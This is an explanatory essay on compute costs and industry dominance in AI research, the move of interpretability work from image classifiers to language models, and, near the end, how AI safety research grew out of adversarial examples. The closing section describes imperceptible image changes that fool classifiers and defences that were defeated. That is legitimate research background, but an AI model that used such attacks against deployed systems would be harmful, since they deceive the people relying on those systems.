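where $C$ is the number of operations in the run, $F$ is the most operations a GPU can do in a second, $u$ is the fraction of that speed that training achieves, and $p$ is the price of a GPU for an hour. Epoch sets $F$ at 9.89 × 10¹⁴. Suppose that training achieves 40% of this speed and a GPU costs $2 an hour. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations then takes about 140 million GPU-hours and costs about $280 million. A laboratory with eight such GPUs would need 2,000 years to finish it.

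In a month, the same eight GPUs could do about 8 × 10²¹ operations for roughly $11,500. That is more computation than BERT needed in 2018, so a group with a modest budget can now train models that only a large company would have attempted a few years ago. But $11,500 is less than a twenty-thousandth of the cost of the $280 million run.

### What universities can afford

Using a model has become much cheaper, while training a leading one has become more expensive. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. The calculation covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a $1,000 experiment would cost about $77 a year from now if the researcher did not need a better model.

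A university group can therefore afford to test models through a company's paid service, fine-tune an open-weight model, or study the internals of one small enough to run on its own GPUs. All three start from an existing model, and since 2022 the most capable available models have mostly been LLMs and diffusion models. A group that wants to work on another kind of model has to pay to train it, and may also need a very large training run to convince reviewers that its method still works at scale.

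Nur Ahmed, who studies the AI industry, told the Financial Times in 2023 that many of the researchers his team spoke to had abandoned lines of work because they felt unable to compete with companies. "They simply don't have the compute or the engineering talent," he said, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*. He did not say how many had done so, or which subjects they gave up.

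Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the capacity is therefore elsewhere, and universities mainly lack the money to rent it.

### Who gained from deep learning

In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed tested whether deep learning had changed which institutions take part in AI research. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some on AI and others on subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. AlexNet's victory in 2012 surprised AI researchers but made little difference to the other conferences, so those conferences were a useful comparison.

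They used a technique called generalised synthetic control. A statistical model learns from the non-AI conferences how publishing changed over time, and fits that pattern to each AI conference's record before 2012. It then predicts how many papers a group of institutions would have published there if deep learning had not taken off. The estimated effect in year $t$ is

$$\delta_t = Y_t - \hat{Y}_t$$

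where $Y_t$ is the real number of papers and $\hat{Y}_t$ is the prediction. The table gives the average effects. University ranks come from the QS World University Rankings.

| Group | Extra papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1 to 50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201 to 300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301 to 500 | −5 |

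The companies' gain is large relative to their average of only 23 papers a year at each computer science conference. The negative numbers mean that lower-ranked universities published fewer AI papers than the model predicted, not necessarily fewer than before. In the life sciences and economics, by contrast, Ahmed and Wahed cite evidence that less prestigious universities had been catching up.

Ahmed and Wahed attribute the gap partly to what they call the compute divide. Training DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $35 million, while Carnegie Mellon's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world, had a budget of $90 million a year. They also compared the words in different groups' papers and found that large technology companies published more on deep learning than universities of either kind.

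The evidence that computing power caused the gap is indirect. The method treats everything that changed only at AI conferences after 2012 as an effect of deep learning, including the companies' growing commercial interest in AI. The top universities also gained almost as much as the companies, though they lacked computing power on the same scale. Ahmed and Wahed attribute this to collaboration with the companies, which worked mainly with elite universities and gave them computing power and data in return for trained scientists. If so, a university's contacts and reputation may have mattered as much as its own computers.

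### Hiring, models and benchmarks

Ahmed and Wahed continued this work with Neil Thompson of MIT in a 2023 paper in *Science*. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the research showed academics were being priced out of deep learning. The same three researchers give the main figures in *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, published by Brookings.

| Measure of industry's role | Earlier | Later |
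|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who went to work in industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that industry led on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Companies came to dominate building models much more than writing papers. In 2020, 62% of the conference papers had no company author. Companies can still influence those papers, because researchers compare their methods with the leading model on a benchmark, and by 2022 that model nearly always came from a company. Industry models were also much larger on older tasks such as ImageNet, where the average industry model in 2021 had 29 times as many parameters as the average academic one.

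Company hiring moves researchers to where the computing equipment is. Companies recruited 30% to 40% of new life sciences PhDs over the same period, while the share in AI rose from below that range to well above it. The number of AI professors whom companies hired from American universities also rose eightfold after 2006, but it remained small. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large companies between 2004 and 2018, or about 12 a year. Losing even one professor can end a group's work on a subject, because the students need a new supervisor.

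Pay explains part of the movement. Ahmed and Wahed cite press reports of AI scientists earning millions of dollars a year, more than most universities could pay. Pay for research and development staff, including company shares, is also a large part of the cost of developing a leading model. It made up 29% to 49% of that cost for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, while energy made up only 2% to 6%. Cheaper chips alone would therefore not let a university build such models.

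### Grants and public computing

Companies also pay for research inside universities. The MIT project FutureTech, which appears in the disclosures of the Brookings article, has grants from Accenture, Microsoft, IBM, the National Science Foundation and the charitable funder Good Ventures. Even research that warns about industry's influence can come from a group with industry funding. Counts of industry-funded papers probably miss a lot of company support, because free models and cloud computing credits may not appear in a paper's funding statement.

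Public spending on AI is much smaller than company spending. American federal agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, and the European Commission planned to spend $1.2 billion. Google's parent company spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2019.

The main American proposal for closing the gap is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers and students computing power, datasets and other tools. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion for it over six years, or about $430 million a year. A year's funding would pay for more than 37,000 of the $11,500 runs described above. It would pay for only two training runs at Stanford HAI's figure for Gemini Ultra, but few academics want to train a model that large.

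Canada already has a national computing service for academics. Requests for GPUs grew 25-fold after 2013, and in recent years the service could meet only 20% of them. Canada also funds research chairs that help universities keep well-known academics. The Brookings article recommends a similar scheme for the United States, because computing power is of little use to a university whose AI researchers have left.

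### Academic and company authors since 2021

Most of the figures above stop before ChatGPT's release. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) studied papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category from 2021 to 2025. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify the papers as academic, company or mixed, based on the authors' affiliations and, where necessary, their email addresses. The classification was correct for 93 of the 100 papers that the researchers checked by hand.

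Many papers, including 37% of those from 2025, gave too little information to classify. Maganur and Kejriwal examined 50 of these from each year and divided the rest in the proportions they found. The table shows the adjusted counts.

| Authors | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 8,056 (64%) | 28,541 (64%) |
| Company only | 1,131 (9%) | 3,911 (9%) |
| Both | 3,332 (27%) | 12,380 (28%) |

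The number of papers grew 3.6-fold, but the mix of authors hardly changed. If rising costs had driven academics out of AI research as a whole, their share should have fallen. They may have stayed by turning to cheaper work, and companies may have published less of their research. Companies' share of LLM papers fell in 2023, when many other people started writing them. The adjusted figures are also rough. Fifteen of the 50 papers examined for 2025 were mixed, and with a sample that small, the true share could easily be five percentage points higher or lower.

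Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether academics and company researchers write together as often as chance would predict. Their index divides the observed share of mixed papers by an expected share. If $p_A$ is the proportion of authors who are academics and $p_I$ the proportion who work for companies, a team of $k$ people chosen at random is mixed with probability

$$P(k) = 1 - p_A^k - p_I^k$$

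The reported team sizes imply that about 72% of the classified authors were academics. A team of five drawn at random would then be mixed about 80% of the time, but in most months only 15% to 25% of papers were mixed. The index usually lay between 0.23 and 0.37. Reassigning the unclassified papers raised the index to between 0.33 and 0.47, still far below 1.

Maganur and Kejriwal suggest that unequal computing power keeps the two groups apart. The index is weak evidence for this, because people mostly write with nearby colleagues rather than with co-authors chosen at random. Chemists at universities and drug companies would probably score below 1 too. A fall in the index over time would be stronger evidence, but the index showed no trend in machine learning or language research and rose slightly in research on how people use computers.

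*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* does find that the proportion of machine learning papers with industry collaboration fell, to 11.4% in 2020 to 2024, while collaboration increased in most of the other subfields it covers. The study attributes the fall to deep learning's costs, which led companies to set up their own research teams, such as Google Brain. These companies then needed academic partners less. Most of that change may have happened before Maganur and Kejriwal's data begin.

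### Why grants follow conferences

Public funding tends to shift to a new model family later than conference programmes do, because funding agencies have standing panels, existing commitments and grants that run for several years. A conference can invite different reviewers and accept different papers within a year.

Grant reviewers also seem to treat novelty differently from journal reviewers. Bao and colleagues cite studies by Boudreau and colleagues (2012), Ayoubi and colleagues (2021) and Shin and colleagues (2022), in which panels marked down novel proposals and favoured ones that extended established work. Bao and colleagues attribute this less to individual prejudice than to a shortage of qualified judges, because a new approach does not yet have a community of experts. At journals, however, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) found that peer review favoured novel manuscripts, and that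 editors preferred novelty even after accounting for reviewers' scores.

A researcher who took up deep learning in 2013 might therefore have done well with conference reviewers but poorly with a grant panel. Companies could pay for such work sooner, which gave them more influence over its early direction. However, Bao and colleagues did not measure grants for deep learning, so the delay in public funding is an inference from how panels usually behave. The delay probably has more to do with panels than with public money. DARPA, a US government agency, relied on its programme managers rather than panels in the 1980s, and their contests redirected speech research within a few years.

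Funders that are slow to change what they fund can also be useful. If conferences abandon a model family too early, multi-year grants may keep a few groups working on it until somebody finds a use for it.

### The dispute over narrowing

Klinger and colleagues explain why a field might neglect alternative technologies even when everyone would benefit from continuing to develop them. Whoever keeps developing a second-best technology pays for it, but the whole field benefits if the leading one later turns out worse than expected. Companies have another reason to concentrate on one technology, because they can spread its cost over many products.

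To find out whether AI research had become narrower, Klinger and colleagues examined 1.84 million arXiv preprints on all subjects, posted up to August 2020. They identified the AI papers by their categories and vocabulary, and a topic model grouped words that tend to appear together into 557 usable topics. They then measured diversity in three ways:

- Balance measures how evenly papers are spread over topics. One version is the sum of squared shares, $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is high when a few topics dominate.
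- The Rao-Stirling index, $\sum_{i\neq j} p_i p_j d_{ij}$, also counts the distance $d_{ij}$ between topics, which is large when they rarely appear in the same paper.
- Weitzman's measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each one has.

A field split equally between recognising cats and recognising dogs is as balanced as one split equally between recognising cats and proving theorems, but it has a lower Rao-Stirling score because its topics are more similar. Weitzman's measure can stay high even if nearly everyone works on one topic, as long as a few people still work on very different ones.

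Balance and the Rao-Stirling index both showed diversity rising strongly after 2012 and levelling off from 2017. The result was similar with another topic model, another way of identifying AI papers, and an equal number of papers from each year. Klinger and colleagues mostly found that diversity had stopped growing, though they see a tendency toward narrowing. By their measures, AI research was still more varied in 2020 than in 2012. Part of the earlier rise may have come from new groups of researchers starting to post on arXiv. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, which used a different set of publications, found topics becoming more unequal over the same years.

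#### Companies compared with universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with and without a company author. They drew 1,000 papers from after 2015 from each group and repeated this 30 times. The company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. They were more often about advertising, recommendation systems and GPUs, while academics more often wrote about medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

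A second test, which compared 188 organisations and controlled for the year and the number of papers, gives weaker evidence that companies are narrower. Only 5 of its 18 estimates show this clearly, with an absolute $t$-value above 1.96. Three of those five come from versions that also give each organisation its own constant. Because organisations rarely change type, these constants would normally absorb any difference between companies and universities. The narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, so prestige or closeness to industry may matter as much as being a company.

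*Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that Klinger and colleagues found that AI papers involving companies also receive about twice as many citations as others. If those papers cover a narrower range of topics, their influence could narrow the field further, though some of the extra citations may reflect better-equipped research.

#### Conference keywords and free-form labels

More recent studies disagree about whether AI research is narrowing. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the five leading topics at ACL took a larger share of papers every year. The share of ACL papers labeled "large language models" rose from 0.3% in 2022 to almost 10% in 2025. *Paper Espresso* concludes instead that AI research is broadening, because new topics keep appearing and the entropy of its topic labels has stayed near 7.9 bits.

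Entropy depends heavily on how finely the labels divide the subject. Suppose a field has four equally popular topics. Its entropy is

$$H = -4\times\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

If one topic then grows to 85% of papers and the other three shrink to 5% each, entropy falls to about 0.85 bits, the same as for 1.8 equally popular topics. But if the software divides the big topic evenly among eight labels, such as "LLM reasoning" and "LLM agents", this adds $0.85\times\log_2 8 = 2.55$ bits, for a total of 3.4, so measured entropy goes up even though most of the field has moved into one subject.

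*Paper Espresso* is susceptible to this problem because Gemini generates the labels instead of choosing them from a fixed list. As more researchers work on LLMs, Gemini can give their papers increasingly specific labels.

The field may also have narrowed in ways the sample doesn't show. Hugging Face users choose the papers, and papers with unusual combinations of topics received about twice as many upvotes as conventional ones, so the list could look more varied than the field. The list begins after researchers had started rushing into language models, so it cannot show what they had already left. The number of papers a month also more than tripled by October 2025. Larger samples pick up more rare topics, which tends to raise measured entropy even when the underlying mix stays the same. Measured entropy could therefore have stayed flat while the field narrowed slightly.

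The ACL result has a different weakness. "Large language models" often refers to a tool, so two papers that share the label may have nothing else in common. One might use an LLM to translate court documents and the other to find errors in medical notes. Ten years earlier, the same two papers would probably have used different models and appeared under different keywords.

Klinger and colleagues' data already showed signs before 2020 that researchers were using fewer kinds of model on a wider range of problems. Topics linked to symbolic methods and to statistical learning outside deep learning lost share, while security, robotics, health and ethics gained. A diversity index that combines methods and applications can stay level while this happens.

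## Interpretability moves from images to language

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. Many interpretability researchers have studied whichever kinds of models the rest of the field was working on. When most machine learning research was on computer vision, they mainly tried to explain image classifiers. Since 2021 the best-known interpretability work has been on language models, although another group of researchers had already been studying those for years.

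### Saliency maps

Researchers began looking inside image classifiers soon after AlexNet. Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what AlexNet's filters had learned (reviewed in Barez, Wu et al., *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Early layers detected edges, while deeper ones responded to more complex patterns.

The dominant method was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to a decision. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much the score $S_c$ for a class $c$ would change if each pixel $x_i$ changed slightly:

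$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Pixels with a large $M_i$ appear bright. If all the bright pixels in a photograph of a boat lie on the water, the classifier may have learned to recognise water.

Such a map is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which pixels the network used. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a test that avoids this problem. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. Maps from the simple formula above did change, but some more elaborate methods produced almost the same picture as before, which suggests that they were mostly tracing the edges in the photograph. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this test among several studies from 2016 to 2020 that made researchers sceptical of saliency.

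### Circuits in a convolutional network

Even a correct saliency map doesn't show what the network computes between the pixels and the answer. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that tries to recover those computations, partly to distinguish it from work on saliency. He and his colleagues published the Circuits articles online between March 2020 and April 2021. They mainly studied GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, a convolutional network that was already several years old.

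The articles describe a network in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and a circuit is a group of connected neurons that computes something from such features. To find out what a neuron detects, the researchers used feature visualisation. A program starts with noise and repeatedly changes the image $x$ in the direction that raises the neuron's activation $a_k$:

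$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a_k(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each change. After many steps, the image shows an exaggerated version of whatever activates the neuron.

One circuit detects curves. Each of its main neurons responds to an arc at a particular angle and gets much of its input from earlier neurons that detect lines and smaller curves. The weights are positive for lines and curves that would lie along the arc, and negative for those that bend the opposite way. The detectors for other angles are roughly rotated copies, so much of what is learned about one applies to the rest. The researchers checked their explanation with a kind of test that had never been required of saliency maps. They set the circuit's parameters, about 50,000 of them, by hand, put the handmade neurons into the network, and recovered most of its original performance.

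Unlike the curve detectors, many neurons responded to several unrelated features. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are a serious problem for understanding a network by labelling its neurons one at a time.

### The separate study of language models

Language researchers had been examining neural networks closely since about 2016, starting with recurrent ones. Barez and colleagues mention an earlier study, from 2015, that found single neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length.

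The most common technique was probing. A researcher feeds sentences into a trained model, records the list of numbers $h$ that one layer produces for each word, and trains a small classifier on those lists to predict something like the word's part of speech:

$$p(y\mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Only $W$ and $b$ change during this training. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the layer contains information about parts of speech. But the language model may never use that information, and a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself. Some early probes seemed to extract more from random lists of numbers than from trained ones, so researchers added control tests and limited how complex a probe could be.

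Attention maps caused a similar argument. They show how much weight a transformer gives to the other words in a sentence when it processes a given word. In BERT, some of the patterns matched grammatical relations. Two 2019 papers, *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation*, debated whether such weights explain a model's output. Other researchers linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax or bias, and often tested these links by switching neurons off.

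BlackboxNLP, a workshop for this research, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at ACL conferences. ACL gave interpretability its own track in 2020. But in machine learning, language still counted as a specialty, and people trained in computer vision had little reason to read these papers.

### The Circuits researchers turn to transformers

In 2021 several of the Circuits researchers, by then at Anthropic, started a second series of articles, this time about transformers. They compared their goal to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe see the new series as part of the wider move from vision to language after GPT-3.

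The most famous early result in language model interpretability was the induction head, a type of attention head. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that a transformer layer carries out in parallel. When a model has read "ABABA", two heads in different layers can work together to predict that the next token is "B".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
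| Token | A | B | A | B | A |
| Added by the first head | – | A | B | A | B |

The first head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token forward, which produces the bottom row. The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5 the current token is A, so the induction head's query matches the keys that contain a copied A, at positions 2 and 4. Both positions hold B, so the head copies B to the output, which makes B a more likely prediction.

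An induction head at position $i$ finds earlier positions $j$ where the preceding token $x_{j-1}$ matches the current token $x_i$, and raises the probability that $x_j$ comes next. The rule works for any tokens, so a model can complete an invented surname the second time it appears in a story, even though the name was never in its training data.

Earlier studies had described what single attention heads do, and this one explained how two heads work together. But the explanation covers only part of how the model makes its prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a complete explanation would also cover how the model detects that "ABABA" repeats, and how attending to the earlier tokens leads it to predict "B".

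### Two communities with similar methods

Many people who took up mechanistic interpretability came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Many worried that language models could threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they feared it might help make AI more capable.

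As a result, newcomers repeated work they had not seen. One example is activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the new community, traced the technique to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, although two teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. He also classed the technique, but not the 2022 paper, as mechanistic. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, publicly complained that another paper ignored about five years of relevant research.

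Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the word "mechanistic" is now often a better guide to who wrote a paper than to its methods. They also think that money and recruitment helped the term spread. Charities associated with effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. From 2021 the training programme MATS brought in people with no background in machine learning, and student societies at elite universities discussed the subject over free meals. Students wanted supervisors who did this kind of work, so established language researchers had good reason to adopt the label.

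This history comes from one side, since Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older language community and their evidence for the clash is largely social media posts by their colleagues. They also assign papers to a community by the lead authors' networks and background, so it is not very surprising that they find culture divides the two communities more than method does. They give no total for the grants and do not try to separate the grants' effect from that of ChatGPT, which was drawing people into language models anyway. Still, they give the newcomers some credit, calling the Circuits approach new and important within computer vision and saying that the mechanistic community made interpretability popular.

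Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, describe scattered groups that gradually came together under one name. They also find work that predates both communities. In the 1990s, for instance, researchers were already extracting simple step-by-step machines from recurrent networks, much as people now look for circuits in language models.

### What carried over from images

Researchers easily extended the ideas of features and circuits from GoogLeNet to transformers, where they again found neurons with several meanings. They explain such neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons, so any one neuron takes part in many features.

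The sparse autoencoder is the best-known attempt to separate them again. It is a small network that converts a layer's activations $h$ into a much longer list $f$, in which most entries should be zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of $L$ penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If training goes well, each entry of $f$ stands for something a person can recognise, such as text about a particular city. Anthropic's results with this method in 2023 led to a lot of follow-up work, and by mid-2024 researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters. This work also had precedents, as language researchers had published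 on sparse codes for words since 2018.

Other parts of the image research did not transfer well. Feature visualisation depends on changing pixels by tiny amounts, but one word cannot be changed gradually into another. Language models also have no obvious counterpart to a family of rotated curve detectors. GoogLeNet has no attention heads, so the first series of articles was little help in understanding them.

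Saliency, which the term "mechanistic" was meant to exclude, came back in another form. Patching activations one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect on an output $y$ from its gradient:

$$\Delta y\approx(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the original activation and $a'$ is its replacement. The calculation closely resembles the one behind a saliency map, but is applied to activations inside the model instead of pixels.

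Some of the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders has since faded. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and made the method a lower priority. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite that report along with a benchmark on which even simple methods steered language models better than sparse autoencoders did.

### Vision after the move

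Image models changed a great deal after GoogLeNet, but people did not find them any easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet images and others on 400 million images from the web.

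The team randomly chose 84 units (neurons or their equivalent) from each model. Crowd workers saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then decided which of two new images activated it more. The reference images were either real photographs or generated by feature visualisation. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

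With real photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs scored slightly lower. For every model tested with both, feature visualisations helped less than photographs. This may be partly because researchers had refined feature visualisation mainly on GoogLeNet, but that cannot explain the lack of progress with photographs.

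Even 80% overstates how interpretable the models are, because the two new images were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with feature visualisations. People could recognise what activated a unit most strongly, but they had a poor idea of how it responded to other images.

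The experiment tests single units, so it would miss features that, according to the superposition hypothesis, are spread across many neurons. It also doesn't test whether more researchers would have made faster progress. Human testing is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000.

#### Prisma

Finding spread-out features requires sparse autoencoders and software for recording and changing activations. Language researchers had both, and vision researchers mostly did not. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides both for vision in a free toolkit that works with more than 75 image and video transformers and includes over 80 trained sparse autoencoders. It keeps the naming conventions of TransformerLens, a popular package for language models, so that people can switch between the two. TransformerLens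 dates from 2022, so the lack of vision tools was more a result of the move to language than a cause of it. But the better software then gave students another reason to choose language.

Sparse autoencoders also behaved differently on images. In GPT-2 Small, a small language model, between 12 and 74 features are typically active for each token. In a version of CLIP, Joseph and colleagues found about 500 or more for each image patch. They suggest that images may contain more information, or that training methods designed for language may not suit vision. They also note that this CLIP model divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens at once. At those rates, a whole image activates features roughly 25,000 times, and a 1,024-token text between 12,000 and 76,000 times. Much of the difference may therefore come from how finely each model divides its input.

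Surprisingly, replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy sometimes improved the model's predictions. This may be because the copy leaves out noise, but nobody has established the reason.

#### How much work stayed with images

Interpretability research on images continued. Moshkovitz and colleagues had an LLM answer questions about 617 explainability papers from the three main machine learning conferences. On average, 46% demonstrated uses in computer vision and 26% in language. The table shows how these shares changed from year to year.

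| Conference | Mainly mechanistic | Vision uses | Language uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | 18% to 23% | 58% to 44% | 23% to 23% |
| ICML, 2023 to 2024 | 8% to 17% | 45% to 47% | 11% to 32% |
| ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | 20% to 30% | 38% to 44% | 32% to 34% |

Mechanistic work gained share at all three conferences, but vision lost share only at NeurIPS. The survey counts vision-language models as vision, so some of the vision papers also concern language models. The ICML figures for 2023 are especially rough because they are based on only about 38 papers.

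Mechanistic interpretability seems to lean toward language. It made up 26.8% of the interpretability papers at ACL in 2025 and 7.7% at CVPR. These percentages match 15 papers out of 56 and 2 out of 26, so a few more mechanistic papers at CVPR would have closed much of the gap.

Outside the conferences, older methods remain more common. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. About 71% had used feature attribution, which includes saliency maps, and 12% had used mechanistic interpretability.

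### The dispute over spreading effort

Sonia Joseph, the lead developer of Prisma, has argued that interpretability researchers should not study only language. The leading AI models now handle images and video as well as text, and Joseph expects any future AI with general human-level abilities to do so too. Joseph also argues that neglected areas need people more, because language already has established methods and a thriving community. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* likewise calls for extending the methods to vision and reinforcement learning.

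One critic replied that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything really useful for any kind of model. The critic compared calling for work on more kinds to worrying about how to build fusion power stations in many countries before anyone had shown that fusion power works. If the method ever succeeded on language, the critic argued, images should not need a wholly different approach. The critic still thought some variety was a reasonable bet, and objected mainly to calling it crucial.

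This is a fair reply to the claim of urgency, but a weak argument for concentrating on language. If the method has not been shown to work anywhere, nobody knows which kind of model offers the best chance of a first success. Another participant in the debate thought it might be image generators. Stable Diffusion produces impressive images with far fewer parameters than a comparable language model, so there is less to explain. Studying language may also mislead researchers by tempting them to look for concepts that already have names. An image generator must represent much about light and texture that most people could not put into words.

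Nanda would put most additional effort into language models. Nanda sees the goal as understanding a frontier model of human-level ability well enough to help make it safe, and thinks such a model is much more likely to descend from today's language models than from image classifiers. But Nanda, whose own expertise is in language, admits that such forecasts are shaky and wants some people to keep working on images, partly to find out how much of the research would still apply if the field abandoned transformers for another architecture. Nanda also worked with Joseph on the framework that Prisma extends, so the two disagree mostly about how much effort each kind of model should get.

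### Growth since 2023 and the return of images

Khanbayov and Kurban found 13 papers with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" at the five conferences they studied in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The conferences also grew, but these papers' share of the total still rose nearly fivefold, from about 0.11% to 0.51%. They expect 300 to 500 such papers a year by 2027.

Searching for the keyword misses much of this work. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues implies about 60 mainly mechanistic papers in 2024 at three of the five conferences, more than twice the keyword count for all five. The label is even rarer in broader databases. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and found 23 items from 2024 that mentioned mechanistic interpretability, compared with 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". None of these counts include forum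 posts, where much of the early work appeared.

Images are now returning to mechanistic research, often as part of models that also contain an LLM. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) found that methods from language research often work on such models with moderate changes, though the results can differ. Studies of LLMs had located factual recall mainly in the middle layers, but one study of image generators found that visual concepts such as an artist's style were spread throughout the network that removes noise. The researchers could locate these concepts precisely only in the part that encodes the text prompt. Extracting a complete circuit for a task was still an unsolved problem for these models in early 2025.

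CVPR 2025 had a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision. By October 2026, researchers had extended this work to models that control robots, as in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026). Barez and colleagues still list transferring methods to models other than transformers as an open problem.

Older techniques from language research remain useful in work on vision-language agents. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model on four visual tasks with GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. The model's success rate in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, rose from 13% to 80%. To test whether its perception had improved, they trained probes at 11 points during training to predict simple facts about the scene, such as the number of boxes.

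Probes on the image encoder hardly improved, staying between 21% and 24% in Sokoban, while probes on a middle layer of the LLM improved from 48% to 64%. Training apparently changed the encoder's representation of the puzzle very little, but changed how the language layers processed it. The LLM also attended slightly more to the image. Zhang and colleagues raised that attention by hand in the untrained model and recovered part of the improvement in answering questions about the scene. However, the measured attention shift was only about 5%, and they had searched for the adjustment that worked best, so attention is probably just one of the causes.

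## Safety research follows the leading models

Interpretability is one branch of AI safety research, which studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Other branches work on making models withstand inputs designed to fool them, rewarding them for what people actually want, and training them on human judgements. Much of this work began with image classifiers and game-playing agents, and researchers have since moved most of it to LLMs. They could reuse some of their earlier work but had to redo the rest.

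### From altered pictures to misused chatbots

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a photograph too small for people to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. A robust classifier gives the right answer even after the worst change that the rules of the test allow. Madry and colleagues (2017) expressed this aim as

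$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The inner part looks for the change $\delta$ to image $x$ that causes the largest error $\ell$, among changes no bigger than $\varepsilon$. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to keep the error low under that change. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, researchers could compare defences on the same images under the same limit.

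Many defences failed soon after publication. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine from that year's ICLR and defeated six completely and one partly. Their work helped establish the testing rule that a defence counts only if it holds up against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it.

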